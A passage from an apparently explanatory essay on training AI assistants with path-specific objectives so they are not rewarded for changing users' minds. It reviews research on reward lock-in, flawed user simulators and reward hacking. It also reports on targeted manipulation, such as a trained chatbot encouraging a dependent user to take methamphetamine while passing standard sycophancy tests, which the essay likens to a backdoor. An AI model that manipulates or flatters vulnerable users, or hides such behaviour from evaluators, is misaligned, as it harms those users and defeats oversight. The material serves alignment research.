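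The weakness of this option is that it still rewards the assistant for agreeing with the user, but with the views the default reply would give her instead of her own. If the default exaggerates the danger, she would rate an alarmist reply highly and a balanced one lower. The developer considers the views produced by the default reply better informed, so the training depends on that judgement being right.

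### Several turns

The recipes differ more in a longer conversation. Suppose the assistant warns the woman in its first reply and she is convinced. In her second message she asks how to raise the side effects with her doctor.

If the developer fixes her state of mind at the first turn, the second reply is scored as if she still wanted to stop and saw no need for a doctor. Helping her prepare for the appointment scores poorly and returning to her original plan scores well, so the assistant would score higher by ignoring what she has learned from it.

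Farquhar and colleagues describe the fixed state in two ways. Their text suggests the initial state, while their summary table uses the state at the time of the current decision. With the current state, the woman who scores the second reply already knows the risk, so help with her appointment scores well. The disadvantage is that if the first reply had agreed with her, the score would accept her greater certainty as given, as it would an accidental false impression, and each agreeing reply would increase the reward for the next.

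This is an incentivised side effect. Farquhar and colleagues relate such cases to Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual Control Incentives* (2021), which points out that an agent can systematically influence a variable that carries information about its reward, even when it has no incentive to control that variable. Here, the woman's views predict which reply will score well, and replies that suit her views strengthen them.

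Still, updating the state seems better than leaving it fixed at the first turn. Context swapping, the earlier remedy in the recommender experiment, gave poor long-run results. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to the method not updating its comparison at each new decision, so that the comparison drifts away from the real situation.

A policy baseline can also restart from her current state at every turn. But to score the first reply by its effect on the whole conversation, the developer must work out her state of mind at later turns as if the assistant had begun with the default reply. If that default is silence or a refusal, there might have been no later turns. If it is an explanation, she would probably have asked different questions. The transcript, however, is robust state and follows the actual replies. If the actual first reply had agreed with her, the developer would be scoring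 a conversation in which she asks how to stop, while assuming the state of mind she would have had after the default reply, when she had decided not to stop.

A state baseline avoids this simulation. A rule for how people's views usually change would give nearly the same result as a fixed state over ten minutes, but over months the choice of rule would matter. In their recommender experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used a rule by which each user's preference for their favourite topic grew slightly at every step. A similar rule for an assistant, by which people grow surer of what they already think, would gradually increase the reward for agreeing with them.

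### Users whose preferences change

Up to this point the woman's mistake has been factual, so one can say which state of mind is better informed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues consider the harder case, in which the user's preferences change and no version of the user is clearly right, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They write θₜ for a person's cognitive state at step t, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and R_θ for the reward function of a person in state θ. Three of the objectives that they compare correspond closely to the options above:

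- real-time reward: the sum over steps of R_θₜ
- initial reward: the sum over steps of R_θ₀
- natural-shift reward: the sum over steps of the average of R_θ, weighted by how likely each state θ would be at that step if the system did nothing

Real-time reward is ordinary training on the user's ratings, and initial reward uses the fixed state from the first turn. Natural-shift reward uses a policy baseline whose default is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues link natural-shift reward to the formula for the path-specific objective.

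In their main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He dislikes them at first, so the first exposure earns −100, but it also makes him a believer, and each later exposure earns 100. For any horizon longer than two steps, real-time reward favours converting him. Under initial reward, the best policy is to leave Bob alone if he starts as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, the best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he loses his belief. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They give the example of a therapy chatbot trained on the current preferences of a user, Charlie, who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage these patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Periodic retraining may not help, because a user whose preferences the system has locked in may express them again.

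Rewarding an assistant according to the user's initial preferences does not even ensure that those preferences stay the same. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek most wants to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. Under initial reward, the assistant encourages him to become one. He then hates the life, which scores −10 per step under his new preferences, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have wanted it. Natural-shift reward leads to the same mistake, since Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant. If the assistant instead replans at each step using Derek's current preferences, it stops encouraging him once he is unhappy. Replanning does not help Bob if he already believes in conspiracy theories, because his current preferences favour more of them.

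Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found problems with all of them.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| Final | The user at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so manipulation can pay even in one step |
| Initial | The user at the start | Lock-in, and Derek's unhappiness |
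| Natural-shift | The user as he would have been without the system | No credit for helping him improve on that, and still fails Derek |
| Constrained real-time | The user at each moment, if the system leaves his development unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The user now, for the next step only | Still rewards clickbait |
| Privileged | One version of the user that the designers consider correct | Designers must choose it, and the system may still push the user away from it |
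| ParetoUD | Every version of the user, each of whom must find the system at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

The last objective, ParetoUD, is their own attempt to allow only unambiguously good influence. In the medicine example, the woman might currently prefer silence to a warning but, after an explanation, prefer silence to agreement. ParetoUD would then forbid both replies, and the assistant would say nothing about a question that affects her health.

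These results come from very small constructed examples with known preferences. Carroll and colleagues present them as proof that each objective can fail, but do not estimate how often it would. They also acknowledge that readers may disagree about which outcomes are bad. One variant has the same formal structure as Bob's case, but the system is a personal trainer that nudges a tired user into becoming energetic, and the influence may seem welcome. The mathematics alone therefore cannot determine the right default. Carroll and colleagues concede that "doing nothing" is hard to define in practice, and recommend more caution about influence where defining it is especially hard.

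Their appendix suggests a partial solution. They doubt that a change in someone's beliefs about the world should count as a change in preferences, and mention an objective that would evaluate outcomes as the user would if their beliefs were correct. A default reply that explains the risk of stopping the tablets comes close to this objective. It would give the woman the facts about blood pressure and let her decide how much risk to accept to end the side effects.

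Facts alone do not always determine which reply to reward. In another of their examples, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. She may understand the nutritional facts equally well both times. A developer will reward refusal if they score the reply by Alice's state at the first request, and placing the order if they score it by her state at the second.

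## Estimating what the user would have thought otherwise

Once a developer has chosen a default reply, the score still depends on two hypotheticals: what the user's state of mind would have been after that reply, and how a user in that state would rate the actual reply.

Estimating what a user would have thought after a different reply is difficult for three reasons. Each user gets one reply, so nobody sees how the same person would have reacted to another. Logs record what users type and how they rate replies, but not what they believe. Over several turns, the user's next message is also an effect of the reply, so no set of experiments could determine the path-specific score.

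### A single exchange

Having only one reply per user matters less for training than it may seem. Training responds to the average score of a reply among users whom the assistant cannot tell apart, so the developer needs averages and not the reaction of one particular person (although an average can hide serious errors about a minority). Randomisation can supply part of what is needed. If the developer sends the default reply to randomly chosen users and then asks what they think, the answers show how often the default leads to each state of mind, z. For a single exchange, the average score of reply a is

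score(a) = sum over z of P(z after the default reply) × average rating of a by users in state z

Suppose that 70 percent of users like the woman who wants to stop her blood-pressure tablets understand the risk after the default reply. In the earlier example, users who understood the risk rated a warning 0.7 and agreement 0.4, while the others rated them 0.3 and 0.8. The warning then averages 0.58 and agreement 0.52. If a faulty survey put the share at 60 percent, the averages would be 0.54 and 0.56, and training would favour agreement.

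The ratings are harder to estimate than the shares. To learn how informed users rate agreement, the developer has to find people who read an agreeing reply and still understood the risk. These people may be unusual. For example, a suspicious person may be both harder to mislead and less likely to give high ratings. The formula would attribute this difference in ratings to the state of mind when it comes from temperament. Randomising the replies does not help, because the developer cannot randomise the state of mind that follows. The estimate is correct only if the developer has measured everything that affects both the state of mind and the rating.

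### When the next message depends on the reply

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when experiments can determine a path-specific effect. In their simplified example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which they treat with painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, while headaches affect it only through the painkillers.

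A researcher might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients received only the antibiotics they would have received without it. No experiment can answer this. Pneumonia affects survival directly and through antibiotics, and the researcher wants to include only the direct effect. The researcher would therefore need to know whether each patient gets pneumonia with AZT and whether the same patient gets it without AZT. An experiment can answer the corresponding question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

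In general, experiments cannot determine the effect of X on Y if some variable W has an open path from X, an open path to Y and a blocked path to Y. If no hidden factor affects more than one variable in the diagram, this is the only case in which the effect cannot be calculated. Statisticians call W a recanting witness. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that each arrow leaving X has to carry a single value, and a recanting witness would require one arrow to carry two.

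Farquhar and colleagues note that path-specific objectives have this problem whenever they cover more than one step, because the robust state after the first action is a recanting witness. In a conversation, the robust state includes the transcript, and therefore the user's next message. That message affects the rating along an approved path, because it determines what the rest of the conversation is about. It also affects the rating along a cut path, because the assistant's answer to it changes what the user thinks.

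Suppose many users ask about stopping their tablets. Whatever the assistant first replies, half of them next ask about side effects and half ask how to stop safely. The assistant answers, and each user ends the conversation thinking about the topic of her second question. She rates the conversation 0.8 if it dealt with what is on her mind and 0.2 if it did not. Every real conversation deals with what is on the user's mind, so every rating is 0.8.

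The path-specific score combines the transcript that follows the actual reply with the state of mind that would have followed the default reply. It therefore depends on whether the same woman would have asked the same question after both replies. The table shows two populations that would look identical in any experiment.

| Population | Asks after the actual reply | Would have asked after the default reply | Path-specific score |
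|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, first half | Side effects | Side effects | 0.8 |
| Steady, second half | Stopping safely | Stopping safely | 0.8 |
| Switching, first half | Side effects | Stopping safely | 0.2 |
| Switching, second half | Stopping safely | Side effects | 0.2 |

A developer who randomised the first reply would find the questions evenly split and the ratings at 0.8 in both populations. Scripting the user's second message would not distinguish the populations either. If a rival reply had a path-specific score of 0.6, the developer could not tell whether to train the model towards it or away from it.

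### Asking users what they believe

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, measured beliefs directly in 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. One such statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial even at high risk. Participants then talked for five to ten turns with one of six versions of a GPT-4o assistant, assigned at random, and rated the statement again. Four versions had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign, and some used a profile of the participant.

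Ratings moved up or down by about 16 points on average. Participants whose assistant had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief. Randomisation can give this kind of result, an average difference between types of assistant.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict how far each person's rating would shift. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek V3.1 each received the statement, the person's first rating and the whole conversation. Their predicted shifts correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46, with a root-mean-square error of 20 to 22 points. The real shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so always guessing the average shift would have been almost as accurate. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores made little difference. On average, GPT-4o underestimated the shift by 1.3 points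 and Llama overestimated it by 2.8. Newer models may do better.

A developer using a path-specific objective has a harder task than these models had, because the conversation they must judge never took place. Correlations were also lowest, between 0.18 and 0.34, for the personalised assistant with a benign aim. That version is probably closer to a sensible default than the versions with harmful aims. For three of the four models, though, the size of the errors did not differ reliably between versions, so the lower correlations may not matter much.

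Automated detectors of manipulation seem to be a poor substitute for asking users. Shen and colleagues ran four published sets of detection prompts on all the conversations. Only one score, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with the size of the shift, at 0.14. Detectors can miss a large shift caused by mild wording, or flag manipulative language that changes nobody's mind.

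*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) analysed 255 conversations in which people rated their belief after every message from a persuader, GPT-5. Among 84 people grouped by how their ratings changed, 44 barely changed, and the other 40 changed a lot early on and then moved partly back. This gives some support to the simplest way to estimate the default, which is to assume that the user's state of mind would have stayed as it was before the reply. That assumption would have been nearly right for about half of these people, even though GPT-5 was trying to change their minds. However, it does nothing about mistaken views that users already hold.

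Surveys also have limits as a routine source of training data. Shen and colleagues measured beliefs only immediately after the conversation, and each person rated one statement the researchers had chosen in advance. They added unrelated questions at the start because asking people about a belief can affect their later answers. An assistant that asked users about their beliefs before every reply would be tiresome and might make them think harder than usual.

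### What logged ratings leave out

Providers have far more ratings than survey answers. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives conditions under which these ratings can show how people would judge replies they never saw. It treats the prompt and replies as a treatment and the person's choice between the replies as the outcome. The ratings are enough if people's recorded choices are the ones they would make when shown those texts, if nothing unrecorded affects both the texts people see and their choices, and if every combination of texts has some chance of occurring.

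The second of these conditions fails when users write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask specialised questions, get replies full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. A model fitted to their ratings might predict that jargon improves medical answers for everyone.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the problem on a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged one group of prompts for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Other researchers had added synthetic labels so that every example had both judgments. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how often the type of prompt matched the rater's aim. When the two always matched in training, all three of their reward models scored just below 55 percent on mismatched examples, where guessing would score 50. Accuracy rose as the two matched less often in training. The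 best design had a separate output for each aim and a penalty for relying on the type of prompt. Training it required knowing each rater's aim, which ordinary logs do not record. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard randomly allocating prompts and replies across a representative population as the gold standard.

The third condition is harder for a path-specific objective to meet, because the score pairs a reply with a state of mind that the reply did not produce. Most people who rate flattery have just been flattered by it, so logs contain few ratings of it from unflattered people. Another experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar indicates how much such gaps can reduce accuracy. They trained reward models on data in which truthfulness and following instructions were increasingly correlated. Accuracy on examples that broke the correlation fell from 64.5 percent with uncorrelated data to 57.8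 percent at a correlation of 0.9. Accuracy on new examples like the training data fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 percent. A developer who tested a rating predictor on held-out logs could therefore miss most of the error.

Collecting more logs may not help either. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates and sometimes misperceives the results. If an option works 40 percent of the time and the user mistakes a third of its failures for successes, he sees it work 60 percent of the time. The paper proves that his choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased user whose option really works 60 percent of the time. Classifiers given up to 800 simulated choices could not tell the two users apart and were right 50.0 percent of the time. Similarly, a user who keeps following an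 assistant's advice may be doing well or may be misreading how things are going, and his behaviour alone may not show which.

Biechy and colleagues could detect a different kind of bias, confirmation bias, by intervening. The surer a user with this bias is that an option works, the more likely he is to dismiss its failures. If an observer makes the option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user abandons it, while a biased user keeps choosing it. In simulations, this distinguished the two within 16 rounds when the observer dictated the choices and within 27 when users chose freely, far fewer than the theoretical bound of 260. It is still unknown whether an observer could identify a biased user without intervening.

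All the users in these experiments were simulated. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 consecutive failures far too disruptive for real users, and they think fabricated outcomes should be prohibited. The problem would be worse with an assistant, because directly testing whether a user would accept a false reassurance requires giving the user one.

### Simulated users

A good enough simulator would remove all three obstacles. The developer could give the same simulated user both replies, inspect its beliefs and continue each conversation for as long as necessary. Farquhar and colleagues calculated their scores this way for the simulated recommender. For an assistant, the obvious simulator is a language model that plays the user, but most of the recent evidence on such models is discouraging.

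In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), six models simulated 391 British participants, one at a time. The participants had rated their position on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments. When the models were given a participant's real starting position, five of the six showed no systematic directional bias in the final position. The models could not produce realistic starting positions themselves. All six chose neutral positions too often, changed position more often than people did but by smaller amounts, and failed to rank the comments by how convincing people found them. Asking the real user for their position before replying may therefore be more useful than having a detailed profile.

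*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared people and models on whether a single argument was persuasive. Agreement was only slight. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 at perfect agreement, was between 0.079 and 0.178. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. They also resisted persuasion more when asked to predict someone's reaction as an observer than when asked to play that person.

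Simulated users in tests of task-oriented assistants have other faults. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The simulators were too cooperative, lacked realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback than people did, and assistants succeeded more often with them. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) notes that the simulated user in τ-bench ends the conversation only when its goal is met, so it can never decide that it no longer wants what it came for. Such a simulator could not represent the woman dropping the idea of stopping her tablets after a default reply. These faults can also go unnoticed. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found that the simulated user broke its own instructions in nearly a quarter of the conversations that counted as successes.

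Some simulators do better, such as the user models trained on real conversations described in the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026). Assistants looked considerably worse with these models than with overly cooperative simulators. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares the whole range of behaviour among real and simulated users, which is a useful check because a simulator can match real users on average and still miss whole groups of people.

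Moore and colleagues built a simulator that explicitly tracks the user's beliefs. It represents the belief under discussion and several related ones as a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities. A language model extracts the claims from each message, the network updates its probabilities, and a language model writes the user's reply. The simulator's conversations averaged 81.3 on a 100-point scale of human-likeness, compared with 80.0 for those of real people and 64.7 for those in which a plain language model played the user. Describing the network in the plain model's prompt did not help. However, another language model gave these scores, so they are weaker evidence than a match with people's actual changes of belief would be.

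### Training against an imperfect simulator

A developer who uses a simulator despite these faults should distinguish errors in the user's estimated state of mind from errors in the predicted rating. The assistant cannot exploit errors in the estimated state, because that state does not depend on the actual reply. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such errors will sometimes occur. These errors can still lead training to favour the wrong reply, as the faulty survey of blood-pressure patients did.

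The predicted rating has to depend on the actual reply, and training can exploit errors in the prediction. Suppose a real user would rate each of 50 candidate replies 0.5, and the predictor makes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 50 predictions would be about 0.72 on average, and training would favour the reply with that prediction only because of the error. Real predictors also make systematic errors, which are worse because the assistant can learn a habit from them. For example, one version of Meta's chatbot overfitted its reward model and used far more emojis.

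Language models used as simulated users are known to give too much weight to credibility, so an assistant trained on their ratings could learn to sound authoritative. They are also easily satisfied, so it could learn that mediocre answers are good enough. Moore and colleagues liken the use of unrealistic simulated targets in persuasion studies to reward hacking, where a system scores well by exploiting flaws in how it is scored. In their tests, a naive persuader persuaded a plain language model playing the target but not the Bayesian simulator, and the choice of simulator changed which leading models seemed most persuasive.

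Simulation can also restore the influence that the objective is supposed to exclude. To predict the rating, the developer might tell a language model to play a user who understands the risk of stopping her tablets, and then show it the actual reply. If the reply is persuasive, the simulated user's beliefs may change before it gives a rating. The rating would then reflect beliefs that the reply produced, and the assistant would again be rewarded for persuading. The developer could check for this by asking the simulated user about its beliefs before and after the reply, and discard ratings from runs in which they changed.

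### Assumptions and bounds

Over several turns, no experiment can provide the estimate, so the developer has to rely on assumptions instead. Statistical methods often assume that certain variables are independent across hypothetical scenarios. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) makes such an assumption and also requires that every treatment is possible for everyone and that no hidden factor distorts the comparisons. In the example of the two populations, it would be enough to assume that what a woman asks after the actual reply is independent of what she would have asked after the default. The two questions would then match half the time, and the score would be 0.5.

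This assumption is hard to believe, since a user who worries about side effects will probably raise them whatever the first reply was. It becomes more plausible if the developer compares only users with similar earlier messages, because those messages reflect some of their lasting concerns. No experiment can test the assumption, since only one of the two conversations happens.

A simulator does not solve this problem. The developer can run the same simulated user twice and get a definite answer, but how the two runs are related depends on how the developer built the simulator. Even a simulator that exactly matches what real people ask after each reply could behave like the steady population when the real one is switching.

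The developer can avoid the assumption by calculating bounds on the score. In the example, the score lies between 0.2 and 0.8, a range too wide to be useful. The range is narrower when people's next messages are predictable. If 90 percent ask about side effects after the actual reply and 80 percent would after the default, the two questions match for between 70 and 90 percent of users, and the score lies between 0.62 and 0.74. Any rival reply that cannot score above 0.62 is then no better, however the two conversations are related, which the developer cannot observe. If the two replies' ranges overlap, the developer could leave that pair out of the training data.

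Another option is to change what the score measures. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) lets the recanting witness take its value under the actual treatment and holds only the later variable at the value it would have had under the reference treatment, given that witness. The paper gives four ways to estimate the resulting effect from proxy variables when some common causes are unmeasured. In the example, the score would use the state of mind the default reply would have produced if the woman had then sent the message she really sent. Survey answers might serve as proxies for her state of mind.

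The drawback is that the actual reply influences that message, and through it the state of mind used in the score. An assistant could score higher by steering her towards the question whose answer would please her most. The proof by Farquhar and colleagues avoids this by deleting the arrows from robust to delicate state, but the easier target restores one of them. *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) offers a definition that one can calculate even with a recanting witness, but a developer would have to prove separately that an assistant trained on it has no incentive to control the user's mind.

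Using a different person's state of mind is safer. The developer could take someone who asked much the same thing and received the default reply, and use that person's later state of mind in the score. The policy baseline of Farquhar and colleagues works similarly, drawing the later state at random from those the default policy would tend to produce. In the example this gives 0.5 for both populations, which is wrong for each. But because the draw does not depend on the actual reply, the assistant still gains nothing by changing the user's mind. The score does lose some of the match between a reply and the person who reads it, and that match is much of the reason for using her rating.

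## Deception aimed at particular users

An estimate of the path-specific score can be right on average but badly wrong for a few users, who may be the easiest to deceive. Williams and colleagues tested what an assistant learns when only a small share of its users reward harmful replies.

### A gameable minority

The therapy-talk setting had two groups of simulated users. Gameable users rewarded encouragement of their harmful wishes, while the others gave better feedback. The assistant also saw notes about each user, presented as its memory of earlier sessions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the character traits in these notes, which implied that gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent and made their own decisions. The assistant was not told which traits went with which ratings.

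When only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while still giving the rest appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users fell, so it probably also occurs below 2 percent.

Every user in training was a different invented person, so Williams and colleagues built matched pairs of users to see what the model was reacting to. In one pair, a restaurant owner has been off methamphetamine for three days and asks whether to take a little to get through his shifts. His message and history are the same in both versions, but the notes describe him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance in one and as open to different ways of managing stress in the other. A model trained on users of whom 10 percent were gameable told the dependent version to take the drug and offered to help the other find alternatives.

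The same model's default behaviour looked safe. When a user with no notes asked whether to try the drug, it advised strongly against it, but two lines of notes about dependence on the chatbot reversed the answer. When the researchers asked whether recommending substance use was ever excusable, it answered that it never was.

Telling a model that a user is gullible may make the task too easy, so Williams and colleagues also tested other cues, in experiments where half the users were gameable.

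| What set gameable users apart | Result |
|---|---|
| Clear differences in the first message, no notes | Learned faster than with notes on gullibility |
| Faint differences in the first message, no notes | Struggled to tell users apart in one turn, but not in two |
| Nothing at the start, only their later reactions | Harmful in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent with others |
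| Notes showing a liking for red instead of blue | Learned faster than with notes on gullibility |

They suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first, which would explain why a favourite colour worked better. The third variant is the most worrying for ordinary users, because an assistant that has to guess which users are gameable also harms users who are not.

When every user was gameable, the trained model differed only slightly from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. When 2 percent were gameable, there was no difference. The test prompts don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Williams and colleagues compare it to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into a model and activates with a trigger, except that here it came from ordinary feedback. They think testers need conversations like those in training to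 find it, and outside testers rarely have them.

### Targeting in the causal diagram

Targeting depends on the arrow in the single-exchange diagram that carries what the user has said, and any notes from earlier sessions, to the reply. It also requires a reward that favours a harmful reply for some of the users this information tells apart.

In an invented example, gameable users rate encouragement 0.9 and candid advice 0.4, while everyone else rates them 0.2 and 0.7. If 2 percent of users are gameable, giving everyone candid advice gets an average rating of 0.694. Encouraging the gameable users and giving everyone else candid advice raises the average to 0.704. The gain is 0.01 on average but 0.5 in each conversation where the assistant changes its reply.

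A path-specific objective changes the assistant's reward but not what it observes. If the developer could compute the objective exactly for every user, the assistant would gain no reward from a gullible user's readiness to believe a lie. Proposition 1 by Farquhar and colleagues already covers this case, because instrumental control incentives are defined conditional on what the agent observes. The result holds however rare the gullible users are and however reliably the assistant can recognise them.

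The guarantee covers deception but not encouragement that pleases users in therapy-talk conversations without changing their minds. The developer also needs a default reply that explains the consequences, as in the case of the woman who wants to stop her tablets.

### A small average error

Suppose the developer has chosen such a default and has to predict the scores. In the state of mind the default would produce, a gameable user would rate candid advice 0.5 and encouragement 0.4. The predictor is accurate for 98 percent of users. For the other 2 percent, it predicts a rating of 0.7 for encouragement, which is 0.3 too high.

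Averaged over all users, the error is 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006. But the assistant trains on replies to particular users, and for the gameable ones encouragement now appears better than candour by 0.2 when it is really worse by 0.1.

The formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* applies to each prompt separately and does not include the share of users who send such prompts, so the rarity of these users matters little. If β is 10 and encouragement makes up 5 percent of the original model's replies to gameable users, using the true scores would lower encouragement to about 2 percent of replies. Using the predicted scores raises it to 28 percent, and a second round raises it to 74 percent.

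The formula is idealised, since a real model with little data from a small group may learn more slowly or apply what it learned from other users. But some training methods give small groups extra weight. If a developer trains on the top sixteenth of conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, and 2 percent of users give the highest ratings, those users can supply almost a third of the positive examples.

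The errors are likely to affect gameable users. Logs contain few ratings of manipulative replies from people who were not swayed by them, and hardly any of those ratings come from easily swayed people. A simulated user instructed to be gullible is also the most likely to change its beliefs before rating the reply.

An overall accuracy check would not reveal the problem. If the developer could compare predictions with true scores for 1,000 randomly chosen users, and the predictor's other errors had a standard deviation of 0.2, the average error would have a standard error of about 0.006, the same size as the bias in that average. Among the 20 gameable users in the sample, the bias of 0.3 would be nearly seven times the standard error and easy to see. But the developer would have to know which 20 users to look at, and the experiment with favourite colours suggests that the cue could be one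 nobody would think to check.

### Hiding the user from the assistant

The developer could instead cut the information arrow by training the assistant without notes, profiles or memory of earlier conversations. If the assistant could not tell gameable users from others at all, the error of 0.3 would average out to 0.006 across all users and would rarely change which reply scores highest.

Hiding traits forces the assistant to compromise between its users. Let p be the share who are gameable, G what they would add to the rating of a harmful reply, and L what the others would subtract. Training favours the harmful reply for everyone if

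p × G > (1 − p) × L

In the invented ratings above, G and L are both 0.5, so gameable users would have to be a majority. L may be much smaller for a mildly flattering reply, because most people don't object strongly to a little undeserved approval. If L is 0.05 and G is still 0.5, it is enough for just over 9 percent of users to be gameable.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested this compromise in a chatbot trained for empathy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, against simulated users whose emotional reactions supplied the reward. Some users wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, but the chatbot could not see this goal. The researchers varied only the share of such users, from 0 to 50 percent. They then gave the models 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, half by people the forum had judged to be at fault, and counted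 how often a reply cleared the poster without naming any fault.

The original model cleared 34 percent of the posters who were at fault. Training without validation-seeking users left that figure almost unchanged, and each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of such users raised it by 3 or 4 points, depending on which language model judged the replies. The chatbot also cleared more of the blameless posters, so it had become readier to approve of everyone rather than less able to distinguish the two groups. Explicitly asking for honesty gave posters who were at fault almost no protection. The share of them cleared rose by 11 points, compared with 13 for those who made no such request.

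When Zhang and colleagues stated the users' goals during training, the model went back to targeting particular users. It cleared at least 96 percent of people who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. Hiding the goals had spread a smaller harm over more people, including those who wanted the truth. Standard tests did not detect this either.

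The experiments used one simulator family and mostly one small chatbot, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real users. The drift towards approval is easier to explain, because the chatbot rarely tried challenging its users during training and so the reward could seldom correct it.

### Traits leak through conversation

The assistant still has to read the user's messages, which contain cues. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the opening message predicted the user's goal poorly, with a balanced accuracy of 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In Williams and colleagues' variant with faint cues, a second turn provided enough information.

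Partial cues matter because users who show them are more likely to be gameable. If 2 percent of users are gameable and a phrase is ten times as common among them as among others, about 17 percent of the people who use it are gameable. That is more than the 9 percent above which mild flattery increases average reward, so training would favour flattering everyone who uses the phrase.

Language models pick up such cues without any training on user ratings. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, studied what three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters infer about their users. They gave each model about 58,000 texts, roughly half real conversations with a chatbot and the rest adversarial prompts, and asked it multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the writer, including education, income, intent and trust in AI. The answers show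 what the model infers, which may be wrong.

Belief Self-Distillation then locates this picture of the user inside the model. After the model reads a conversation, one learned map compresses its internal state into 128 numbers. A second map adds those numbers to the internal state of another copy of the model, which has not seen the conversation. Training adjusts only the two maps, until the second copy's answers about the user match the first's. Since the second copy has no other source of information about the user, the 128 numbers must contain that information.

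Holmov and colleagues could read the model's inferences from these numbers nearly as well as from the full internal state, and they could also change those inferences. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing the compressed representation flipped 78 percent of the model's answers about the targeted attribute, compared with 21 percent for a similar edit to the full internal state and 13 percent for a random edit. In one of their examples, lowering the user's inferred income led the model to recommend cheaper travel, although the user's words had not changed.

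Deleting a profile leaves much of the assistant's information about the user in place, and a simple test may fail to show how much. Probes trained on messages in which users stated their traits outright scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar messages, but about 0.4 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on them. A developer who checked only for stated traits could wrongly conclude that the assistant no longer had any information about its users.

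A developer could try to erase inferred user traits from the model's internal state, but these are entangled with others the developer wants to keep. In all three models, the direction from a sceptical user to a trusting one was almost the same as the direction from an adversarial user to a benign one. Inferred intent affects whether the model refuses a request. Editing that inference towards "benign" in Llama-3.1-8B cut refusals of harmful requests from 98 to 62 percent. Erasing the inference about a user's trust, so that the assistant could not exploit it, might therefore also weaken its defence against people who mean harm. Holmov and colleagues did not test erasure, and their edits were imprecise. In Llama, an edit aimed at one attribute also flipped 37 percent of answers about the others.

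An assistant that knows nothing about a user may still make assumptions about them. The average user representation in the three models was male, European, middle-income and benign, though only "benign" was a confident inference. *Social Priors* (2026) shows that training text can change such assumptions. Models fine-tuned on documents that described users as exploiting others attributed bad intent to 78 percent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 percent for models that had read about users with other motives. Seeing a user's earlier requests also changed their judgements less than it changed the other models' judgements. Hiding users' traits from an assistant leaves in place, for every user, whatever assumptions its training text produced.

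### What personalisation is worth

Information about the user also improves replies. A teacher explains fractions differently to a child and an accountant, and an assistant that forgets an allergy may suggest an unsafe recipe. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for learning individual preferences, but concedes that a model with information about someone's biases and emotional vulnerabilities could tailor its manipulation to that person.

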